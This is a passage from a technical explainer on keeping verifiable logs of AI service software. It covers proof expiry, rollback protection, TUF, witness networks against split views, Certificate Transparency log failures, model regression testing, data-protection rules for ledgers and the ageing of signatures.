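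The auditors recommended two fixes. In the short term, Meta could put a version number in each image and a minimum version in the app, and raise the minimum with each app update. In the longer term, it could make every proof expire after 24 hours and republish its artifacts daily to get new proofs.

Meta chose expiry, with periods that vary by type of artifact. Phones now reject the proof for a server image once it is more than three weeks old. Hess and colleagues marked the finding as resolved, but said Meta could strengthen the control by shortening these periods.

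### Versions 7 and 8 under three rules

Suppose an AI service with 10 million users is running version 7, which has a hole that exposes messages. On day 0 the operator logs version 8, moves everyone onto it and stops renewing proofs for version 7. On day 2 it releases an app update that sets the minimum version to 8. Each week, half of the phones that still lack the update install it. The table shows how many phones would accept a server running version 7.

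| Day | No expiry | Minimum version in the app | 24-hour proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1 | 10 million | 10 million | None |
| 9 | 10 million | 5 million | None |
| 30 | 10 million | 625,000 | None |

With no expiry, an insider could bring back version 7 years later and still reach everyone. With a minimum version, the average phone remains exposed for

$$2 + \frac{7}{\ln 2} \approx 12 \text{ days}$$

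Some real users never update their apps, however, and would remain exposed indefinitely. The 24-hour rule protects every phone within a day, even if its owner does nothing. Under Meta's three-week rule, an insider might still reach all 10 million phones on day 20 but would reach none on day 22.

A minimum version works only if the processor's measurement includes the version number. Otherwise the insider could relabel version 7 as version 8. Meta was considering a redesign in which applications would load separately onto a base image, and Hess and colleagues suggested measuring such a number there. The base image could then refuse any application with a lower number than its own, without waiting for an app update.

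Expiry works only if the operator stops renewing the old version. An operator that automatically republished its whole list every day would renew version 7 too. An insider could also try to secretly put version 7 back on the list, but that would create a new, dated record of an old hash, which outsiders could spot. Short-lived proofs therefore also give outsiders a daily list of the versions the operator still vouches for.

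### When the log goes down

The disadvantage of expiring proofs is that the service stops if the operator can't renew them. Phones would then reject both version 7 and version 8, even though version 8 had no known flaw.

Suppose proofs last *V* hours and the operator renews them every *R* hours. Just before a renewal, the current proof has *V* − *R* hours left, so the service is sure to survive any outage shorter than that:

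$$\text{longest outage certain to be harmless} = V - R$$

A withdrawn version stays usable for up to *V* hours. If the operator renews 24-hour proofs once a day, an outage when renewal is due stops the service at once. Renewing them every eight hours lets the service survive a 16-hour outage without exposing users for any longer. Three-week proofs renewed weekly would allow a two-week outage, but expose users for up to three weeks.

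Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* recommends renewing two or three times as often as necessary and raising an alarm at every failure, so that nothing stops until several renewals have failed. The post describes expiry as worthwhile for critical systems that already have staff on call day and night, but advises against it for most open-source projects, where renewals may depend on one developer's home computer.

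Designers also have to decide what a device does when its information gets too old. Web browsers carry a list of approved certificate logs. Tong (2026) notes in a mailing-list post, *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, that Chrome and Firefox stop enforcing Certificate Transparency if that list goes 70 days without an update. This keeps websites working, and browsers still check certificates in other ways, but an attacker who can block updates for that long can turn off the Certificate Transparency check.

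A phone about to send private messages to an AI to be summarized should probably refuse, because the user loses only the summary. The choice is harder for an AI that nurses rely on to check prescriptions, since stopping it could also hurt patients. A hospital might accept a longer expiry period for such a system and keep a manual procedure ready.

### Lists of withdrawn versions

An operator can also publish a revocation list of versions that devices must refuse. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for trusted computing on small devices, proposes one for vulnerable firmware. Phones block version 7 as soon as they receive the list, and version 8 needs no daily renewal.

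A phone with an old list can't detect that the list is out of date, so an attacker who withholds the new one can keep the phone accepting version 7. The list therefore needs an expiry date as well, but then an outage raises the same problem as before.

Revoking one component can also invalidate evidence about others. In the system that *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes, a TEE builds or examines a private program and signs a certificate of the result. If the chip maker later revokes the firmware the TEE was running, the certificate becomes invalid, and somebody has to repeat the work on a repaired machine. If the build is reproducible, the operator gets the same program again and needs only a new certificate. Otherwise, the rebuilt program may have a different hash, in which case the operator has to redeploy it.

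### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing software updates that combines version checks with expiry. Work on it began in late 2009, after two researchers found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. One of its principles, according to TUF's *Security*, is that trust should expire if nobody renews it.

TUF separates the list of approved files from the statement that the list is current. It uses four kinds of signed file:

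| File | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Root | The keys that devices should trust for the other three |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the approved files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot |

An automated process signs the timestamp file frequently. The root keys stay offline, and changing them requires signatures from several root keys. Someone who steals only the timestamp key therefore can't approve a malicious program.

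To withdraw version 7, the operator publishes a new targets file without it, followed by a new snapshot and timestamp. Suppose a phone has already received timestamp file 210. If an attacker sends file 203, which leads to a list that still includes version 7, the phone rejects it because its number is lower. The attacker could instead keep sending file 210, which TUF calls a freeze attack. This can block the update, but file 210 has an expiry date, after which the phone can detect that it may be missing updates.

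Version checks protect devices that have already recorded a newer file. A new phone has no record of file 210, so it could accept file 203 until file 203 expires.

A thief with the right keys could exploit version numbers by publishing a file with an enormous one. Phones would then reject every genuine update as a rollback. To recover, the operator replaces the stolen keys, which makes phones delete their stored version numbers.

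These checks are easy to get wrong. According to a vulnerability notice from Cybersecurity Help, the Go implementation of TUF checked for rollbacks incorrectly, so a remote attacker could make devices install older software.

TUF could work alongside an append-only log. The log would list every version the operator had released, and TUF's targets file would list the versions the operator still approved. An investigator could find version 7 in the log, while a phone would look for version 8 in the targets file.

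### Going back on purpose

Sometimes the operator needs to return to an older version. Suppose version 8 fixes a flaw in version 7 but also makes a safety filter block requests for emergency help. Version 6 had neither problem. If the app requires version 8 or later, phones will reject version 6, and the engineers must rebuild it with a higher version number while users wait.

In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier security systems for treating every rollback as an attack. Those systems use a hardware counter that can only go up, and reject any data that carries an old count. The paper's system, REBOUND, treats a return to an older version as a new event. A trusted program checks whether policy permits the return, then records who requested it and why. Administrators can also mark compromised versions as ineligible.

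The system has to protect the current list of eligible versions. If the list sits in ordinary storage, an attacker can show an administrator last month's list, with its genuine signature, and the administrator may restore a version that colleagues have since banned. REBOUND prevents this by binding the policy to the system's current state. In tests on a software-release service, it added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5 per cent to the time for complex ones. That is a small delay to accept for being able to undo a bad fix quickly, though the policy still needs to limit who can order a rollback.

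### How Apple retires old releases

Apple has explained less about withdrawal than Meta has. Apple promised at the launch of Private Cloud Compute that nobody could remove a release from the log without detection. Neither that announcement nor Apple's October 2024 post for researchers gives a rule for retiring old releases, so both leave open whether a phone would accept a release from last year.

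Apple could probably retire a release on the server side. It must sign all the code and approve it for each server, so it could withhold approval from old versions. It already does something similar with phones. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, the update process checks that a device installs only operating system versions Apple currently authorises. 9to5Mac's *Apple stops signing iOS 26.5.1 after critical security fix release* reports that Apple released a security fix on 29 June 2026 and stopped authorising the previous version about a week later.

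Private Cloud Compute's operating system is based partly on iOS, so Apple may use the same method there. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that Apple also controls software approval on Google's servers, which should make it hard for Google to restore an old release without Apple. But Apple both grants and withdraws these approvals, so a user who worries about Apple's staff would want the phone to enforce an expiry date as well.

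### Urgent fixes and slow ones

Some people want phones to accept a new version only after researchers have had time to examine it. Under a seven-day rule, the operator would publish version 8 but keep running version 7 for another week, giving attackers the same opening as a delayed smart contract upgrade.

Logging the hash first and publishing the image later avoids the delay. Hess and colleagues wanted Meta to prepare a response plan for each component and to patch newly disclosed firmware flaws immediately, in a way outsiders could later verify from the log. A seven-day rule with an exception for emergencies might also work, but a malicious operator could call any change an emergency, so outsiders would at least need a record of each exception and a deadline for reviewing it.

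Often something other than the ledger delays a patch. In an audit, Hess and colleagues found that Meta's server images contained outdated versions of two cryptographic libraries, Mbed TLS and OpenSSL. Both had known timing flaws, which can let an attacker learn about a secret key by measuring how long a calculation takes. The auditors found no flaw that would expose keys or users' data in Meta's system, but they still wanted prompt updates because someone who controls the server can measure a TEE's activity unusually closely. Because a company's general security team may treat such flaws as minor, the auditors advised Meta to set separate priorities for its TEEs.

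Meta updated Mbed TLS but kept the old version of OpenSSL. The company said the latest version was significantly slower and that it knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw. The auditors recorded the finding as partly resolved. Nothing in the log prevented Meta from updating OpenSSL, so a system that is easy to patch can still go unpatched when the fix has other drawbacks.

### What a published fix reveals

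Once the patched version 8 is public, anyone who also has version 7 can compare the two and use the changes to find the vulnerability. Apple's research kit for Private Cloud Compute gives anyone the old releases as well as the new ones, which honest researchers need but attackers can also use.

AI has made it much easier to work out what a finished program does. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, October 2026) explains that this work suits AI agents because they can automatically check the result against the original. They can check rebuilt server code against a published server image in the same way.

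Auditors could use these tools to read images they can't rebuild from source, such as Meta's. Attackers have less to read because they can start with the few functions that changed in version 8, so the tools probably help them more in the first days after a fix. Auditors gain more over the following months, especially if they have saved every image and can search them all for a newly discovered type of flaw.

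An operator can reduce the danger by logging and deploying version 8, waiting until phones no longer accept version 7, and only then publishing the new image. Attackers who then find the hole can't use it against this service. The operator should wait a day with 24-hour proofs and three weeks with three-week proofs, so shorter expiry lets researchers see the new image sooner. Other companies that use the same faulty library may still need more time to patch it.

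### Testing a replacement model

Replacing a model's weights can bring back a flaw that the operator thought it had fixed. A correction to an ordinary program stays in the source code until somebody changes it, but a correction to a model may exist only as a few hundred training examples. Suppose version 7 sometimes recommends a dangerous drug dose, and engineers fine-tune it on corrective examples to make version 8. If they later train version 9 from the original base model without those examples, the dangerous advice can return. Version 9 has a new hash, so a ban on version 7's hash won't block it.

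Each replacement therefore needs fresh tests, and the operator should keep a test for every flaw it has fixed. It also needs to know whether the new model is worse in other ways. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, offers a cheaper way to find out for models whose answers are simply right or wrong. If the old and new models give the same answer to a request, the update can't have made that answer worse. So if they disagree on a share ρ of requests, the change in the error rate, Δ, satisfies

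$$|\Delta| \le \rho$$

Suppose a filter sorts requests into safe and dangerous, and its old and new versions disagree on 0.4 per cent of them. The new version's error rate can be at most 0.4 percentage points higher than the old one's, so nobody has to check any answers by hand. If the two versions disagree more often, people check a sample of the disagreements.

In Balachandran's experiments, 56 per cent of harmless updates passed without any human checking. When people had to check answers, they checked a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for ordinary random sampling. At 30 seconds an answer, that takes under three hours instead of about 24, which matters when the update is an urgent fix.

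This method doesn't replace testing old flaws one by one. If the dangerous dose appears in one request in 100,000, its return would raise the error rate by only 0.001 percentage points. Balachandran's method can examine chosen groups of requests separately, such as questions about drugs, but somebody has to think of the right group. Balachandran excludes open-ended text, so the guarantee doesn't cover a chatbot's ordinary answers. The method also runs both models on live requests, which would be unwise if the operator had withdrawn the old one for leaking data.

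### Weights that people have downloaded

Expiry dates and revocation lists work for an online service because the user's phone can refuse to connect to the operator's server. Someone who downloads a model runs it on their own computer, where no other device has to approve it. The developer can remove version 7 from a model-sharing website and log a notice of withdrawal, but existing copies will keep working.

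Software that loads models could check for such notices automatically, much as TUF checks for updates. This would help people who want the safe version, but someone who prefers version 7 because its safety training is easier to bypass can turn off the check.

A withdrawal notice that identifies version 7 by its hash would also not cover compressed and fine-tuned copies, whose hashes differ. The people who made those copies would have to issue their own notices, and many are volunteers who may have moved on. A watermark might show that a copy descends from version 7, but it couldn't stop anyone from running it. A developer who wants the ability to withdraw a model completely has to keep its weights private and offer it only through servers the developer controls.

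## Who keeps the ledger and who checks it

Noticing and withdrawing a flawed version of the software depends on users and researchers reading the same ledger. Whoever keeps the ledger is best placed to show them different copies. People therefore disagree about whether a single company can keep it or it belongs on a public blockchain.

### Split views

Suppose a log's operator wants to help an AI company run doctored software. The operator keeps two copies of the log, identical up to the millionth entry, after which only copy A lists the doctored version. Showing copy A to some users' phones and copy B to researchers is called a split view. Every proof checks out because each copy is consistent with itself. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots would prove the fraud, but someone has to compare them.

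A-SIT, Austria's centre for secure information technology, lists several defences. Users can pass tree heads to one another, called gossip, or fetch them anonymously so that the operator can't tell whom to deceive. Gossip usually happens after the phone has used the software, and an attacker who controls the phone's network connection can block it.

Witnesses can expose the problem earlier. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed for each log.

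1. The operator sends each witness a new tree head, with a consistency proof from the last one that witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof and adds its own signature.
3. The operator attaches these signatures to the inclusion proofs it gives out.
4. A phone rejects any proof without enough signatures from witnesses it knows.

An honest witness that has signed copy A won't sign copy B, because B doesn't extend A. Suppose there are *M* witnesses, phones require *k* signatures, and *f* witnesses are dishonest and will sign anything. Two copies need 2*k* signatures between them. The honest witnesses can supply at most *M* − *f* of these and the dishonest ones 2*f*, so a split view requires

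$$f \ge 2k - M$$

If there are 15 witnesses and phones require ten signatures, the operator needs five dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting copies of the log signed. If phones require only eight, one is enough. But when ten are required, the log can't issue usable proofs if six witnesses are offline, which could delay an urgent patch. Researchers also have to require signatures from the same group of witnesses as the phones do, or the operator could show each copy to a separate group.

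Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 small devices that custodians keep running. An earlier network had watched several logs, including those for Go, Sigstore and Android, but its organisers struggled to update the software and add new logs. The new devices have reproducible builds and record their own updates in a log. All 15 depend on the reputation of one team, TrustFabric, so for some attacks they may amount to a single witness. Transparency.dev wants more independent organisations to join. It also warns that witnesses check whether a log has been rewritten, not what it contains, so they would sign an intact log full of malicious software.

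### Cloudflare's log for Meta

Cloudflare's log for Private Processing gives outsiders less to work with. Cloudflare signs and dates the current hash of each artifact at regular intervals, called epochs, but nothing links one epoch to the next. Hess and colleagues explain that Cloudflare could show one hash for an epoch to a researcher following the log, and a different hash for the same epoch to someone who starts later. The two would have to compare every epoch to notice. The auditors suggested including the previous value in each new one:

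$$D_{X+1} = H(D_X \,\|\, T_{X+1})$$

Here *D<sub>X</sub>* is the log's value at epoch *X* and *T* is the artifact's new hash. Two people whose latest values match would then know they have the same history. The auditors recommended a Merkle tree as a longer-term fix. Meta left the finding unresolved, replying that cheating would require two companies and that future versions would let outsiders verify the log cryptographically.

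WhatsApp keeps a directory of the keys that encrypt people's messages, and another company, Cloudflare, already helps to audit it. Each version of the directory, called an epoch, is linked to the one before by including its root hash. Cloudflare confirms that no epoch is missing or duplicated, checks separately that each update followed the directory's rules, and publishes the results. Anyone can repeat the checks with a free program.

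Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. The users' protection is that Cloudflare's reputation would suffer if anyone caught it cheating.

### A blockchain, a witnessed log or a private ledger

| | Public blockchain | Witnessed log | Company's internal ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom users must trust | Most of the network, and whichever computer reports its contents to their phone | Enough of the witnesses | The company |
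| Cost | A fee for each entry, which the company doesn't control | Servers, plus the witnesses' equipment | Very little |
| Delay before a new version is usable | Several blocks, at 12 seconds each on Ethereum | Until enough witnesses reply | Almost none |
| Who can refuse an entry | No single party | The log's operator | The company |

The last row gives the best argument for a blockchain. A log operator in a dispute with an AI company could refuse to record the company's patch, and phones would then reject the repaired software. Blocking a patch this way is much harder on a public blockchain, although Allen and colleagues note that some public blockchains have had repeated outages. They also want supporters of decentralised AI to publish more rigorous cost comparisons with centralised systems.

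A blockchain still requires some trust. Few phones keep a copy of the ledger, so a phone that gets ledger data from someone else's computer without checking it can receive false data. The people who run the network can also make exceptions, as Ethereum's did when they reversed the DAO theft.

For most AI services, a witnessed log seems the better choice, because using two logs with different operators easily reduces its main weakness. A company could also put the log's latest root on a blockchain every hour, which would take 24 hashes a day however many entries the log had. Researchers could then check their copies of the log against those roots. An internal ledger like FICO's is adequate for a company's own records, but not for convincing outsiders.

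### A test log and a check that failed

The choice of ledger makes little difference if the software that checks it is faulty. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs, and each proof named the log it came from. When Hess and colleagues examined the system in early 2025, phones did not check that name. A malicious engineer at Meta could have recorded a doctored image in an unmonitored test log with few access controls. Phones would have accepted the image, and researchers watching the main log would not have seen it. The auditors rated this flaw high severity.

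Phones now reject proofs from logs that aren't on a trusted list. Hess and colleagues considered the issue resolved but also wanted phones to specify the type of server they need. Otherwise, an attacker could send a request to a genuine server meant for a different job, such as one that screens summaries instead of writing them.

The auditors found another mistake on the servers themselves. Each server was supposed to check that its weights and prompts were in the log before it started work. Its instructions included the check but no command to stop if the check failed. When Hess and colleagues altered an artifact, the server printed an error and started anyway, and users had no way to tell. Meta added the missing instruction, and tests confirmed that a failed check now stops the server. The auditors also recommended routine tests with deliberately altered artifacts, because tests using only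 correct artifacts would have passed despite the mistake.

### One flipped bit

Yeti 2022, a log of website certificates run by the company DigiCert, failed in 2021 without being attacked. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June, a monitoring service called Cert Spotter calculated a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries and found that it didn't match the one DigiCert had signed. Cert Spotter's founder traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. Flipping each bit of that entry's correct hash in turn showed that a single bit was wrong in the log (Ayer, 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*). O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault and wrote that a hardware error or a cosmic ray can cause such a flip.

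DigiCert couldn't repair the log. To do so, it would have had to either find a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which is infeasible, or sign a second root for the same number of entries, which is what a dishonest operator would do. Three weeks later, Chrome stopped counting new receipts from the log.

Websites kept working because browsers didn't rely on one log. According to Ayer, Chrome and Apple required each certificate to have receipts from two to five logs. Each log had to be approved when it issued its receipt, and at least one had to still be approved. If an AI service's phone app held only one log's key and that log failed, the company would have to release an app update before anyone could use newly patched software. Including a spare log's key from the start avoids this.

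Cloudflare's simpler log would probably have survived, since its epochs are separate and Cloudflare could have signed a corrected hash, though it could sign a false correction just as easily.

Certificate logs other than Yeti 2022 have also failed. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal. One came from a security breach and two from cosmic rays. Most of the others came from log design or operating mistakes. In 2016 an operator used a real log's key for a test log, and in 2020 another connected a test log to the real logs' database. Ibarra Lopez (2025) reports in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that DigiCert's Yeti 2025 also had unrecoverable errors.

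Six of the fatal failures involved logs that signed a promise to add a certificate but never added it. The same fault in a software log would be serious, because phones that accept a promise could run a version that researchers never see. Ayer recommends that logs store the new tree head before they reply, and estimates that this and a few other changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, writes that with newer kinds of log, users' software checks inclusion proofs instead of promises.

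### How many people are watching

There seems to be no public count of the people or organisations that monitor software logs. The nearest figure is the 15 witness devices, which don't inspect software. Certificate logs do have active monitors. At least three parties noticed the error in the Yeti 2022 log: Cert Spotter, Google's Chrome team and someone running an open-source version of Cert Spotter.

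Certificates are also easier to monitor than software images. A bank can search the logs for its own name and spot a certificate it never ordered. Somebody judging a new hash in Meta's log has to obtain the image and study it, and usually has less to gain than a bank protecting its own website. Hess and colleagues therefore wanted public tools that automatically collect, verify and archive everything in the logs. Such tools would at least show when an image was missing or didn't match its hash, leaving researchers more time to study the software.

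### Review under a confidentiality agreement

Meta's weights and prompts are private, but Hess and colleagues say security reviewers can examine them under a contract and a confidentiality agreement. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the prompts in 2025 and judged them suitable for their tasks. They also identified the model that wrote the summaries as Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. If Meta published its exact method, outsiders could in principle hash those weights and look for the hash in the log. The model that screened the summaries was private.

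A confidential review is much better than none, since a reviewer can read a prompt and notice an instruction that a hash would not reveal. But Meta chooses and pays the reviewers, and users have to trust their account of what they saw. Bakos Lang and colleagues wanted Meta to state clearly which materials are public, which are available under an agreement and which nobody outside the company can see.

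Reviewers could log a signed statement giving the hash of each prompt they read, the date, and the tests they ran. Anyone could then count the later prompts that no outsider had reviewed, without seeing their text.

### Secrets and personal data

Some information should never go into a permanent record. If an engineer publishes a system prompt on a blockchain that still contains a database password, the company can change the password, but it can't do much if the prompt contains a customer's home address. Records of what an AI did for each user are the most likely to contain personal data, but version records can too. Sigstore's entries identify the developer who signed the software, often by email address.

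European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025 and finalised them on 7 July 2026 as *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). It strongly discourages storing personal data as plain text and says organisations should favour permissioned blockchains, where it is clearer who is responsible. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, but the law doesn't exempt such records.

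PPC Land (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, an organisation can't refuse erasure because it is technically difficult. If it can't delete an entry, it has to anonymise it, and if it hasn't planned for this, it might have to delete the whole chain. A later entry can sometimes correct an earlier one, though the mistake stays visible.

Hashing personal data isn't enough to hide it. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tries a billion hashes a second can find the number behind a hash within ten seconds. Adding a long random secret before hashing prevents this as long as the secret stays private, but according to PPC Land, the guidelines still treat the result as personal data.

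A cryptographic commitment can go further. One common kind is

$$C = g^{m} h^{r}$$

where *m* is the data written as a number, *r* is a random secret, and *g* and *h* are public values from a suitable mathematical group. The ledger holds only *C*, and the organisation keeps *m* and *r* elsewhere. To prove what it recorded, it reveals both. To erase the record, it deletes both. Every possible *m* has some *r* that gives the same *C*, so *C* alone then reveals nothing, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

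However, anyone who can work out how *g* and *h* are related can pass off false data as the original. Today's computers can't find that relationship for well-chosen values, but a large quantum computer could, so this kind of commitment may not remain reliable evidence.

### Signatures that age

Signatures on a ledger have the same problem. If someone in 2040 can forge signatures from a 2026 key, they can fabricate a 2026 log in which a company released a safer version than it did.

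In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had made it cheaper to attack 1024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used signature method. Keys of that length were already obsolete. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

One result concerns padding, the fixed data that RSA software adds to prevent forgery before it signs a message. A Russian news report, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), explains that padding gives no protection if the attacker controls about half or more of the signed block. The new attack improves on the best earlier one by a factor of 1,600, and takes less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to break the key itself. The other result cuts the computation needed to break each additional key by a factor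 of about 30 when an attacker targets many at once, which matters for archives because they may contain thousands of old keys.

These attacks don't threaten the systems described here. AMD's certificates, for example, use 4,096-bit RSA keys, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues. But a record meant to last for decades will probably outlive its first algorithm, so its keepers need to sign it again while the old signature is still sound:

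$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{new}}\big(\text{date} \,\|\, \text{root} \,\|\, \sigma_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Someone who checks the record in 2040 verifies the new signature and confirms that it is dated before the first practical attack on the old algorithm. A forger can still imitate the old signature but can't produce a new one with an early date unless the new signer helps. Independent witnesses should therefore sign as well. If nobody re-signs the record before the old algorithm is broken, nobody can tell which old signatures are genuine.

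The replacement may have flaws too. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers that had survived two years of expert review. About 60 hours of work by the AI reduced the effort needed to break HAWK's smallest test version from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the US standards process. Signing a record with two unrelated methods is safer, since a forger would have to break both.

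Quantum-resistant signatures are also bigger. One standard version, ML-DSA-65, takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, which is common today. Ten witnesses' signatures would grow from 640 bytes to about 33 kilobytes. A phone can easily download that, but a busy log would have to send it with every proof.

Replacing an ageing hash function is harder than replacing a signature. If SHA-256 became weak enough for someone to repair Yeti 2022, a forger could also make a different file that matched an old entry. Signing the old hash again wouldn't help, because both files would match it. Somebody would have to hash the original file with a stronger function before SHA-256 became that weak. If a log holds only hashes, the operator, or whoever holds copies for it, therefore has to keep every old program, prompt and set of weights, including withdrawn versions.
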